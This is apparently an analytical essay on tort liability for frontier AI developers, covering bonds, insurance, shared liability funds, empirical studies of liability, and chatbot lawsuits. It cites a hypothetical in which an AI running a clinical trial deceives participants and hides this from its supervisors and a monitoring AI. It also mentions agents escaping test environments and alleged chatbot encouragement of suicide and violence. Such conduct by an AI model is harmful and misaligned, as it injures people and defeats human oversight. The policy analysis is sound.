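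*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) compares Texas producers that already needed a bond with similar ones that did not need one yet. This was possible because the requirement took effect in March 2002, but each producer had to comply only when it next renewed its annual licence. The state had assigned the renewal months, so producers could not choose when the rule would apply to them.

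Many small producers left the industry. Among producers active since before 1997, the share leaving in a year rose from about 17% to 28% for the smallest fifth and stayed at 7% for the largest fifth, according to the article's online appendix. The number of orphan wells left by departing companies fell from about 16 a month to about 3. Violations of water protection rules fell by roughly a quarter. Blowouts, in which a driller loses control of the pressure in a well, fell by 69%, or by 51% when Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison.

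The finding about companies leaving is the most reliable because it is based on the assigned renewal months. The environmental results rely mainly on comparing Texas before and after the change, so something else could have contributed to them. The comparison with Louisiana makes a nationwide cause less likely. Companies taking more care was also only part of the reason for the improvement, since the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) notes that the small producers with the worst records left the market and production shifted to larger companies.

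The bonds were also small. Plugging a well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, according to the NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, so a $25,000 bond covers at most an eighth of the cost of plugging ten wells. By April 2026 Texas had more than 12,000 orphan wells, 37% more than a year earlier, as Oil & Gas Watch reports. A bond requirement can change which companies take part in a dangerous business, but they still have a reason to walk away if the clean-up costs far more than the bond.

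### Moving dangerous work to small companies

A large company can limit its potential losses by having a smaller one do its most dangerous work. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) studied this incentive in industries whose workers might fall ill many years after exposure to a harmful substance. By the time the workers sued, a small company could have closed or paid out its money to its owners. Ringleb and Wiggins linked changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in the number of small corporations entering risky industries, and suggested that companies were moving hazardous work into separate firms to protect their assets.

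Evidence from comparing different industries, states or sizes of company is weaker than the evidence from Texas because, as Boomhower points out, these may differ in other ways. *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, a study of American states' pollution laws, found that strict liability reduced toxic releases. Small companies may have specialised in riskier processes because they were partly sheltered from liability, but the number of small companies had not necessarily grown.

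Companies can also sell liabilities they already have. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that low-earning American oil and gas wells are especially likely to be sold to companies with lower revenue, which are then less likely to plug them.

Training its largest models costs so much that a frontier developer could not easily hand the work to a small company. But it could have a thinly funded subsidiary or contractor run risky AI agents, or license a model to a start-up that sells the most dangerous applications. A law that exempted small companies from liability would make these arrangements more attractive. As a remedy, Shavell discusses extending liability to a wealthier company that can control the one doing the work, such as its parent. This would work well for a subsidiary, but less well for an independent start-up that the developer cannot supervise.

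### Whether developers already fear a catastrophe enough

An important objection to this argument is that a developer already has strong reasons to avoid a catastrophe. If its model helped to kill thousands of people, its customers would leave, its staff would resign and the government might close it down. The threat of a lawsuit would seem to add little to these reasons.

The objection is partly right, but it concerns the developer's total loss from a catastrophe. A developer deciding whether to take one more precaution has to compare its cost with the resulting reduction in the developer's own expected loss, so even a developer that greatly fears a catastrophe can stop spending on safety too early.

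Suppose a large developer is worth $500 billion, and its next model could cause a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of harm. In a catastrophe, the developer would lose $300 billion of its value if it were not liable for the harm, and all $500 billion if it were. Delaying the model for more testing would cost $400 million and make the catastrophe less likely by 0.1 percentage points.

The delay would spare society $1 billion of expected harm, so it is clearly worthwhile. Without liability, it would save the developer only $300 million, and the developer would go ahead without waiting. Liability would raise that saving to $500 million, which is enough to make the developer wait. This is true even though the developer would have lost most of its value without liability.

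If a catastrophe would have destroyed the developer completely even without lawsuits, the objection would be correct and liability would add nothing. But the developer's interests would still differ from society's. If the delay cost $700 million, it would be worth more to society than it cost, but the developer would refuse it with or without liability.

For a start-up with $300 million to lose, the same delay would be worth only $300,000. The start-up may also be likely to fail for ordinary commercial reasons. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) describes research by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric on how this risk of failure affects safety. A company whose main danger is an accident may take more care than is best for society, because its owners would lose years of future profits along with its present assets. But if the main danger is running out of money,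 a company takes less care than the ordinary judgment-proof calculation predicts, because spending on safety would make it run out sooner.

A large listed developer is normally more like the first kind of company and could probably pay for a $2 billion accident. But one that believes it must win a race to survive may behave more like a start-up, since it too could see delay as the greater danger.

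Some harms would be too large for any developer to pay for. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) compares the possible cost of an AI catastrophe to that of Hurricane Katrina, estimated at $125 billion, and the coronavirus pandemic, estimated at $16 trillion for the United States alone.

### Punitive damages for a near miss

Weil accepts that no court could make a developer pay for a catastrophe of this size, because the developer would be bankrupt or the courts might no longer be working. He proposes collecting the money earlier, when a system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have done far more.

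In Weil's example, a company has an AI system run a clinical trial for a risky new drug. The system has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part. It hides this from its human supervisors and from a second AI system meant to monitor it. The drug makes the participants seriously ill, and they sue.

One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million altogether. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion. Weil would add this as punitive damages, so each participant would receive $20 million on top of the $100,000.

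Under this proposal, a developer that could never pay for a catastrophe still has a reason to reduce the risk of one, because it expects to pay for the risk itself. But the developer must be able to pay the $2 billion. The start-up with $300 million could not, so the proposal has the most effect on companies large enough to survive paying for a near miss.

The award also depends heavily on the estimated chance of a catastrophe, which nobody can measure well. If the jury put it at 0.02%, the punitive damages would be $200 million. At 2%, they would be $20 billion. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk has to rest on some estimate of that risk, and that a jury would know more than a regulator because it would have seen how the system failed. This is a fair point, but a jury would have to choose a specific figure, and two juries could reasonably choose very different ones, while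 a regulator can require a company to isolate its systems without settling on a figure first.

American law is a further obstacle. Weil thinks most victims of AI could not prove the malice or recklessness that punitive damages normally require, though he believes state courts or legislatures could drop this requirement. But the US Supreme Court limits punitive damages to roughly ten times the loss, and states cannot remove that limit because it rests on the constitutional right to due process. Weil's calculation requires punitive damages of 200 times the loss. At nine times the loss, they would be $90 million, or 4.5% of the required amount.

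The Court has made exceptions, as in *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), where it upheld punitive damages 526 times the loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm if it had succeeded. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it said that the relevant potential harm was harm to the plaintiff, and that a jury may not punish a company directly for harming people outside the lawsuit. Nearly everyone an AI catastrophe would have hurt would be outside the lawsuit over the clinical trial, so Weil's proposal probably needs the Court to change its approach.

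There may also be no near miss. Suppose only one in ten deployments with this level of risk leads to a near miss and a successful lawsuit. If the court awarded the full $2 billion of expected harm, the developer would pay only $200 million on average, so the award would have to be $20 billion. Weil acknowledges that his proposal works badly if such warnings are unlikely. The breach of Hugging Face suggests that there will be some warning before AI agents cause a disaster by hacking, but a criminal might use a model to build a biological weapon without any warning.

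Companies might also learn to prevent only the small harms. A developer could train its systems not to deceive people in clinical trials without finding out why they deceive people at all. It would face fewer lawsuits, but the danger of a catastrophe would remain and the public would lose a warning sign. Weil accepts that this could happen, though he sees no strong reason to expect it.

### Compulsory insurance

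Insurance lets a company pay a regular premium instead of a loss it could never cover. But a judgment-proof company has little reason to buy it. The developer with $300 million to lose expects to pay $15 million if it takes no precautions and has no insurance. With basic precautions and full cover, it would pay $60 million, because most of the premium would be for harm that victims would otherwise bear. This is another argument for Weil's proposal to require insurance, with the required amount rising as models become more dangerous.

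A requirement to carry insurance works well if the insurer can see how careful the developer is and sets the premium to match. Even a developer with only $300 million would then take basic precautions, because doing so would cut its premium by $60 million.

If the insurer cannot see which precautions a developer takes, requiring insurance can make matters worse. For example, an uninsured developer with $1 billion to lose might expect to pay $50 million with no precautions and $40 million with basic ones, so it would take the basic ones. With full insurance at a fixed premium, it would gain nothing from precautions and would take none. The insurer would expect this and charge $100 million. A system worth only $50 million a year would then stay off the market, which is better than releasing it, but one worth $150 million a year would be sold without precautions.

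Insurers can check some of an AI developer's precautions fairly easily, such as whether it runs agents on computers without internet access. It is much harder to check whether managers take worrying test results seriously. Shavell makes a similar distinction for a nuclear plant, where an insurer can see the safety equipment but may not be able to tell how well the company trains its operators.

The alternative to compulsory insurance is to require a company to have a minimum amount of its own money. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that this may be better when insurers cannot observe care, since it does not weaken the remaining companies' incentives to take care. But it can exclude companies whose work is worth doing. A rule that developers must have $2 billion would shut out one with $300 million, even if its system was worth far more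 than the $60 million that precautions and expected harm would cost. The rule would also leave fewer companies in the industry.

Insurers' record in other industries is mixed. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, describes how American car insurers jointly paid for an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in a crash. Individual drivers could hardly have organised this, and insurers benefit from every accident it prevents. Other insurers have charged too little to win customers, or encouraged companies to hide information and tick boxes to avoid liability.

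Trout concludes that insurance is most likely to make an industry safer when accidents are rare, very large and harmful to outsiders. Customers do little to discourage such accidents, and managers tend to underestimate them. But he does not expect the market to provide the right insurance for frontier AI on its own. He proposes a narrow requirement to insure against catastrophic risks, designed to encourage the largest developers to set up one specialised insurer, preferably one they own together. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer it owned alone, because it would only be insuring itself.

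Many insurers are trying to avoid AI risks. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies by using standard clauses from Verisk, a company that drafts policy wording. If no insurer will sell the required cover, compulsory insurance amounts to a ban for any developer whose investors will not put up the money instead. Weil accepts this result and thinks such a developer should not deploy its system. However, an insurer may refuse because it has too little data to set a price, rather than because the system is especially dangerous.

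No insurer could pay for a $1 trillion catastrophe either, so any policy would have a limit, and the judgment-proof problem would remain for harm above that limit.

### The nuclear industry's shared insurance

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover the worst accidents. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators of nuclear plants to buy insurance and in return limited what they could owe. The operator of a large reactor must now carry $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, all the operators must contribute up to roughly $160 million for each reactor they run, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would have to decide whether to help victims further.

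The shared fund gives victims a much better chance of compensation than a single operator could. It also gives each operator a financial interest in how safely the others run their plants. But every operator contributes the same amount per reactor, so a careful company does not pay less. Trout notes that when the government provided part of the cover, it also made no attempt to match its charges to each plant's risk.

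A legal limit on liability creates the same problem as a company's inability to pay. Suppose the developer in the accident example could pay $2 billion, but a law limited its liability to $300 million. Its expected costs would again be $15 million, $26 million and $48 million, and it would take no precautions unless a regulator required them.

Nuclear plants do have such a regulator. Weil does not endorse the arrangement even for nuclear power, where he thinks the accompanying regulation almost entirely stifled development. But he points out that officials at least know how to make a reactor safe, whereas nobody can write rules that would make very capable AI systems safe. He therefore opposes limiting what AI developers owe for a catastrophe, which some proposed laws would do. His objection applies much more to the limit than to the shared fund, which a legislature could adopt without the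 limit.

### Making developers pay for one another

Friedman similarly proposes that if a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. He models the idea on the American state funds that use money from surviving insurers to pay policyholders when an insurance company fails.

In the accident example, a developer with $300 million causes $2 billion of harm, and four other developers share the remaining $1.7 billion. Together, the four can expect to pay $85 million if the first developer takes no precautions and $34 million if it takes basic ones. They could therefore give it the $20 million it needs for basic precautions and still be $31 million better off.

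The first developer's own incentives do not change, since it still has only $300 million to lose. The scheme makes that developer more careful only if the other developers can influence it. They might share safety tools, agree on common tests or refuse to do business with a developer that ignored them. Friedman thinks they would also have more reason to do safety research, because a method that made a competitor's model safer would reduce what they might have to pay.

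But a developer would have to show competitors enough of its work for them to judge it, and developers already withhold information from outside evaluators to protect their intellectual property. Friedman suggests an exemption from antitrust law so that companies can make safety agreements. A few large companies could misuse it, for example by agreeing on expensive tests that would keep new competitors out.

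Friedman would charge each developer according to how risky it is, using a formula based on figures such as its computing power, model size and AI revenue. These figures measure a developer's size better than its care. A developer that doubled its spending on safety would still owe the same share. The formula would have to include evidence of precautions to reward them, and whoever applied it would then have the same problem as an insurer in observing how careful a developer is.

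A developer might also take more risks if it knew that others would pay for the harm it caused. Friedman's main answer is that others should pay only after the developer has used up its own money. He would consider exceptions for a company whose collapse would be dangerous, for instance because a less careful competitor might acquire its technology. Each exception would give a developer some hope of surviving a catastrophe it had caused, and so weaken its reason to prevent one.

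The scheme would be most useful for accidents that would ruin one developer but not the whole industry. It would greatly improve victims' chances of being compensated after a $2 billion accident at a start-up, and perhaps after one on the scale of Hurricane Katrina. Even together, the frontier developers could not pay for the damage from another pandemic.

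## What liability has done in other industries

Premise 5 of the argument for liability is that it makes companies take more care. The bond requirement in Texas had roughly this effect on oil producers, although part of the improvement came from the worst producers leaving the industry. Studies of medicine, small aircraft and medical devices find that people and companies respond to the threat of lawsuits, but often in ways other than taking more care.

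### Hospitals after states capped damages

American patients can sue for malpractice if careless treatment injures them. Many states have capped what these patients can win for pain and suffering. If liability makes doctors and hospitals careful, care should get worse after a state adopts a cap.

*The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) compared five states that capped medical malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005 with other states. It measured care with Patient Safety Indicators, which count mishaps that hospitals can often prevent, such as leaving an object inside a patient after surgery. Certain non-fatal mishaps became more common after the caps, but deaths did not. The main weakness is that only five states changed their law, all at about the same time, so something else that happened in those states could have contributed to the increase.

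Most other researchers have not found such an effect. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies. Outside obstetrics, 15 of the 20 studies of deaths found no link with the risk of being sued. None of the seven studies of hospital readmissions and avoidable admissions found one either. Five of the 12 studies of other measures, such as safety indicators and patient satisfaction, found a significant link in some analyses.

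A newer and larger review, *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026), assessed more than 100 findings and concluded that caps on damages for pain and suffering generally did not make patients worse off. The Kentucky Hospital Association paid for the review, and hospitals benefit from caps, but its conclusion about quality is close to that of Mello and colleagues.

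These reviews don't prove that liability has no effect on safety. Courtemanche and Garuccio acknowledge that many studies were too imprecise to rule out a meaningful effect. *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial on the review by Mello and colleagues, warns that considering changes in law together with other measures of risk, such as insurance premiums, may have hidden real effects. A cap also cannot make doctors less careful if they don't know about it, and the editorial points out that doctors have an incomplete understanding of the law that hardly reflects their real exposure to lawsuits.

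### Military hospitals where some patients cannot sue

In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) studied a much bigger difference in liability. From 2003 to 2013, the period they examined, active-duty members of the US armed forces could not sue over careless treatment in a military hospital. Their families and military retirees could sue over treatment in the same hospital, and all three groups could sue over careless treatment in a civilian hospital.

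Frakes and Gruber compared active-duty patients in military hospitals, who could not sue, with those in civilian hospitals, who could. Military hospitals may treat patients differently for other reasons, so Frakes and Gruber subtracted the corresponding difference among patients who could sue in both places. They also used the closure of several military hospitals, which moved some active-duty patients into civilian hospitals and so gave them the right to sue.

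Patients who could not sue received about 5% less inpatient care and 22% less diagnostic testing, according to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary of a study by Frakes and Gruber. The study found no measurable harm to these patients. Liability therefore seems to have led doctors to order extra tests of little value, a practice known as defensive medicine. In the accident model, this is like a developer taking thorough precautions when basic ones would be best.

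The study's main weakness is that its patients and doctors were unusual. Active-duty patients are healthier than most people. Frakes and Gruber report that fewer than one in 200 patients in their sample died within 90 days, so extra tests could have saved few lives. Military doctors are also more likely to earn a salary, while doctors who are paid for each test have another reason to order more.

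The findings from military hospitals and from the five states appear to conflict. Removing liability should do more damage than capping it, yet only the caps seem to have made care less safe. The two studies may capture different kinds of care. Families and retirees could still sue the military hospitals, so these hospitals had a reason to train nurses well and prevent infections. Such measures protect every patient, including those who can't sue, so a comparison between patients in the same hospital will mostly miss their effect. A state cap applies to all patients, so it weakens a hospital's reason to take these measures. Liability could therefore make a hospital safer as a whole while leading its doctors to order needless tests, but neither study tests this explanation directly.

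Insurance may also explain why caps on damages often have little effect. Most doctors carry malpractice insurance, so a smaller award mainly saves the insurer money. Even with a cap, doctors who are sued still suffer stress, lost time and damage to their reputation, which immunity would spare them.

### The legal standard and shared blame

The standard of care the law sets for doctors may matter more than how much they have to pay in damages. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality?*, used hospital records to study states that changed how their courts define negligence. Care appeared to improve when states raised the standard, but Frakes and Jena found no decline when states lowered it or capped damages. Courtemanche and Garuccio add that the improvement came in areas where care had been poor. This fits the theory of negligence, because raising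 the standard gives a new reason to improve only to those who fall below it.

Several states have limited joint and several liability, with a less expected effect. In the studies that Courtemanche and Garuccio reviewed, six results show better obstetric care after such a limit, three show no clear change and none shows worse care. This may be because a careless doctor could no longer leave a wealthier hospital to pay most of the award.

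This is some evidence against Nguyen and colleagues' proposal to apply joint and several liability to AI. A deployer might take less care if it expected the developer to pay its share. The risk is smaller if the developer can recover that share from the deployer afterwards, which it can do only if the deployer has the money.

### Small aircraft whose makers could no longer be sued

In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which ended manufacturers' product liability for small aircraft more than 18 years old. The act immediately applied to about 65% of small aircraft. In the simplest theory of liability, less liability means less care and more accidents.

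Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, found the opposite. They compared aircraft over and under 18 years old, before and after the law, allowing for differences between models and the effects of age. An aircraft's annual chance of an accident had been about 0.74%, and losing liability cover reduced it by about 11%. In a 2013 Marginal Revolution blog post, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*, Tabarrok puts the reduction at 13.6% in the version of the study published in 2012.

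The likely reason is that owners and pilots became more careful. Suppose an extra inspection costs $600 and reduces the yearly chance of a $200,000 crash from 1% to 0.5%. It is worth paying for because it prevents $1,000 of expected harm. But an owner who expects to recover half the loss from the manufacturer saves only $500, so they will skip it. Once the owner can no longer sue, the inspection saves them the full $1,000, so they have a reason to pay for it.

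People take less care when someone else will pay for the harm, which economists call moral hazard. In Helland and Tabarrok's model, whenever an aircraft's manufacturer and owner split the loss from an accident, each gets only a matching share of the benefit of its own care, and so has too little reason to be careful. Letting the manufacturer use the owner's carelessness as a defence helps only partly, because it does not discourage unnecessary flights.

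As this explanation predicts, owners retired old aircraft sooner and flew much less at night. Helland and Tabarrok also examined accidents that investigators blamed entirely on the weather, since these should involve a fairly typical mix of careful and careless pilots. In this group, aircraft without liability cover were more likely to have been inspected in the past year, and their pilots were more likely to have filed a flight plan and worn seat belts.

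The study can isolate what owners did because manufacturers had designed these aircraft at least 18 years earlier and could do little to change them. The result therefore does not show that manufacturers ignore liability. The law might have led them to design less durable aircraft from 1994 onwards, but none of those would have turned 18 until 2012, and the data end in 2003.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. The reduction seems to have come entirely from minor accidents, but these were only 12% of the total and would have had to almost disappear to account for it. Helland and Tabarrok consider that implausible and put little weight on the breakdown. When they compared only 17-year-old and 19-year-old aircraft, they found a 15% reduction, but it was not statistically significant.

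Liability can also affect safety by changing which products people use. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that the aircraft industry's liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. They attribute a 90% fall in sales of new aircraft to this increase. Owners kept flying old aircraft instead, which they estimate raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Some people built their own aircraft, which crash more often. The link between liability and the fall in sales is the weak point in this argument, because the recession of the early 1980s and other changes may also have reduced sales.

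### Research spending and new medical devices

Liability may also lead companies to do more research or less. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s that faced different liability costs. Research spending relative to company size increased with liability costs when those costs were low or moderate, but decreased with them when they were very high. For the average company in the sample, liability raised research spending by an estimated 15%.

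The study did not examine a change in law, so it is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the aviation study. Companies that do a lot of research may sell newer and riskier products, which would raise their liability costs. Research spending also includes work unrelated to safety. An AI developer that responded to liability by spending 15% more on research might spend most of the increase on making its models more capable.

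*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) examines a sudden increase in the risk of lawsuits against companies that supplied materials for medical implants. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its implants failed. Patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer used in the implants and had far more money than Vitek. Suppliers of silicone for breast implants faced similar lawsuits. Many suppliers then stopped selling to makers of all kinds of implants, since those sales were a small part of their business.

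Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants. Implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. Patients' fear of implants could have caused some of the decline, but American companies' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which had easier access to other suppliers. The suppliers' own research on polymers did not measurably decline.

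The main weakness is that patents measure invention, not benefit to patients. Galasso and Luo estimate that losing these devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, but their estimate does not account for the injuries some of the devices would have caused.

Galasso and Luo's newer study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026), found a narrower effect. After a lawsuit against a leading medical device company, both that company and its competitors introduced fewer new products of the kind involved in the lawsuit. They did not introduce fewer products of other kinds or patent less.

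The two studies probably differ because of who was sued. A lawsuit against a maker of hip implants mostly worries its competitors, but DuPont was a supplier that many kinds of implant depended on. Viscusi and Moore's results differ from those on implants because a manufacturer can often reduce its liability by improving its product. DuPont could do little about how Vitek designed a jaw implant, so its easiest response was to stop selling.

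### Who controls the risk from an AI system

Like DuPont, frontier developers sell one general-purpose product to many industries, and Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where suppliers might withdraw. They think withdrawal is most likely when harm is hard to predict and many customers are small companies that would go bankrupt if sued. Both conditions apply to a developer whose customers include medical start-ups. Such a developer might respond to liability by banning medical uses of its model, which would prevent some injuries but also deprive patients of useful products.

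However, a developer can do much more than DuPont could to make its product safer. It can train the model to recognise dangerous doses, test it on medical questions and monitor how customers use it. If these steps cost less than the medical business is worth, the developer has a reason to stay in the market and take them. In 1998 Congress exempted from liability suppliers that took no part in designing or making an implant, and implant patents recovered four to five years later. A similar exemption for AI developers would be harder to justify, because the developer's training shapes everything the model does in the customer's product.

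The aviation study is most relevant to AI users who can prevent harm themselves, such as a company that can limit an AI agent's access to its files. It is much less relevant to outsiders, such as a patient harmed because malware shut down a hospital, who could not have prevented the harm. Moral hazard is therefore a better argument against liability to customers than against liability to outsiders.

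The comparison with old aircraft also depends on how a developer releases its model. A model whose weights the developer published years ago is more like a 20-year-old aircraft, because its maker can do little to change it. A developer can still repair a model that it runs on its own servers, and removing liability could make it less willing to do so. Nelson and Drews's finding about home-built aircraft also suggests that if liability made the main developers' models expensive or restrictive, some users might switch to downloaded models with weaker safeguards.

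### Slow courts and unfamiliar harm

Companies can react to lawsuits long before courts decide them. Implant patents began to fall in 1990, the year Vitek went bankrupt. Congress did not protect suppliers until 1998, so patenting took more than a decade to recover. AI developers might react as quickly to a wave of lawsuits, and it could take more than a decade to find out whether they had overreacted.

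By the time a court rules on an AI model, its developer will usually have replaced it several times. The ruling can still be useful, but more so if it concerns a practice that continues from one model to the next, such as how a company monitors its agents, than if it concerns a flaw that later models do not have.

Courts can handle familiar harms more easily than new ones. Doctors have treated the same conditions for decades, so a court can ask what a competent doctor would have done, and Frakes and Jena's results suggest that raising this standard can improve care. Similar standards exist for some AI mistakes, such as recommending the wrong dose of a common drug. But if an AI agent finds a new way to escape its test environment, there may be no established practice to compare the developer's with. Even under strict liability, the developer would have to guess which precautions would work.

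It is easier to learn how to prevent a harm that happens often. In Frakes and Gruber's sample, about 1.5% of patients had a safety incident, which is enough for a large hospital to see whether a new procedure reduces them. Harmful advice from chatbots may be common enough for developers and insurers to learn in the same way.

Liability's effect on catastrophes is harder to measure. Suppose liability halved the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 1%. The chance of getting through 20 years without one would then be 82%, compared with 67% without liability. Twenty years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that liability had worked. Researchers would have to study smaller incidents, such as break-ins by AI agents, and could not be sure that whatever prevents those would also prevent a catastrophe.

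## The lawsuits against chatbot companies

Since 2024, families and state governments have filed dozens of lawsuits over harm they blame on AI chatbots. These cases offer the first direct evidence on whether AI companies respond to liability. Most of the people harmed were users, and many were children, but in a few cases a user killed someone else.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is a chatbot service where users create and talk with fictional characters. Two former Google engineers founded the company behind it, Character Technologies, in 2021. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google in a federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. According to Infobae's *Disney pagará USD 20 millones a Character.AI por una licencia* (2026), she alleged that a chatbot had cultivated an emotionally dependent and sexually exploitative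 relationship with him.

The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, but in May 2025 she let most of it proceed. A judge at this stage assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would be enough to win under the law. Conway therefore did not decide whether the chatbot had caused the boy's death.

She did make two important preliminary rulings, which National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) summarises. She treated the chatbot as a product because Garcia's claims concerned specific features of its design. She also said she was not prepared, at that point, to hold that the chatbot's output was constitutionally protected speech.

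Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to license Character.AI's technology and hired its founders. Google argued that it was a separate company and not responsible. Conway let Garcia pursue a claim that Google had knowingly assisted Character.AI's wrongdoing.

The judge had scheduled a trial for November 2026, but in January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others on undisclosed terms. Her rulings are therefore one trial judge's early view, which other courts do not have to follow.

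Character.AI's legal trouble continued after the settlements. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that Kentucky sued the company that same month and that Pennsylvania sued in May, alleging that a chatbot had claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist. By October, 46 states and territories were investigating the company.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the coordinated cases

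In August 2025 the Raines, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and drew him away from people who could have helped. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. It replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been at risk long before he used ChatGPT, and that he had broken the company's terms by getting around the chatbot's safeguards.

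More families sued that autumn. In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy granted a request to coordinate twelve cases, including the Raines', as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431. Coordination puts similar lawsuits before one judge so the parties don't have to argue the same points in several courts. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) records that OpenAI supported the request and the Raines opposed it. Murphy also paused all twelve cases until a coordination judge took over, a setback for the Raines, who had sued first.

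Tech Justice Law, a campaign group that represents many of the plaintiffs, helped to file four more cases on 14 October 2026 and expects them to join the proceeding (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

### When the victim was not the user

One of the twelve cases concerns Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself in August 2025. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. The son's estate sued OpenAI separately in federal court, alleging that the chatbot confirmed his belief that his mother was spying on him.

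OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the son's case because the state case covered the same events, but he refused on 13 April 2026. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, he reasoned that a model might encourage violence against others without encouraging self-harm, or the reverse, so the state case might not settle both questions. He did not rule on whether OpenAI was to blame.

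Adams's case is the better test of whether liability protects outsiders. Her son could have stopped using ChatGPT, but her estate alleges that his use of it harmed her.

OpenAI also faces three suits in a Florida federal court over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. One plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI answered that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October 2026 it added that a chatbot's maker is not liable when a criminal uses factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

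This defence is close to the one that worked for the fertiliser maker after the Oklahoma City bombing. It is strong if ChatGPT only gave the gunman facts he could have found in a library. It is much weaker if the plaintiffs can prove that ChatGPT encouraged him, because a chatbot, unlike fertiliser, can respond to what its user says he intends to do.

### The state lawsuits

Florida's government sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight more suits, one in each state's courts. These eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages.

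The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the harms the states describe include encouragement of violence, suicide and delusions; dangerous medical advice; and bad tax advice. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents, and the complaints cite the company's admissions about the Hugging Face breach.

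A state suing under consumer protection law has an easier case to prove than a family suing over a death. If the state sues over a deceptive claim, it generally has to show that the claim was likely to mislead people, without tracing a death to a particular conversation. It also may not matter whether ChatGPT is legally a product, since companies can deceive people about a service too.

The suits also give voluntary promises some legal force. The attorneys general cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research as part of what they call a façade of safety. But the suits may do more to make companies honest about safety than to make them careful, since a company can respond by promising less.

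### Whether a chatbot is a product

OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings in the California proceeding. If the court agrees, the plaintiffs will lose their product liability claims. The Raines also claim negligence, which applies to services as well as products, so National Law Review goes too far in saying that such a ruling would decide the case.

American courts have long distinguished a physical product from the ideas in it. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom guide, and a federal appeals court held that the book's publisher was not strictly liable for its contents. The judges contrasted the guide with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools. They suggested that software that fails to work as designed might also be a product.

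A chatbot has something in common with both the guide and the chart. Its answers contain ideas, but the company also decides how long the chatbot remembers a conversation, whether it checks a user's age and when it ends a conversation. Conway allowed product claims about these design choices without treating every sentence as a product. This seems right to me, because a company can test and change a design feature much as a carmaker can test a brake.

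Plaintiffs can describe almost any harmful answer as the result of a design choice. If a chatbot gives bad advice because of how its developer trained it, a court will have to decide whether the complaint is about the training or the advice.

### Whether its output is protected speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits courts' power to award damages for speech. In Garcia's case, Character.AI argued that its users had a right to receive what the chatbot wrote, not that the chatbot itself had a right to speak. Conway agreed that the company could raise its users' rights, but declined at that stage to hold that the output was speech.

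The defence has serious arguments. A company that feared damages might make its chatbot refuse to discuss suicide at all, even with people whom a conversation would help. Readers also benefit from information whoever or whatever produced it. On the other side, nobody at Character.AI chose the words that the boy read or meant to express anything by them, so they differ from the words in an author's book.

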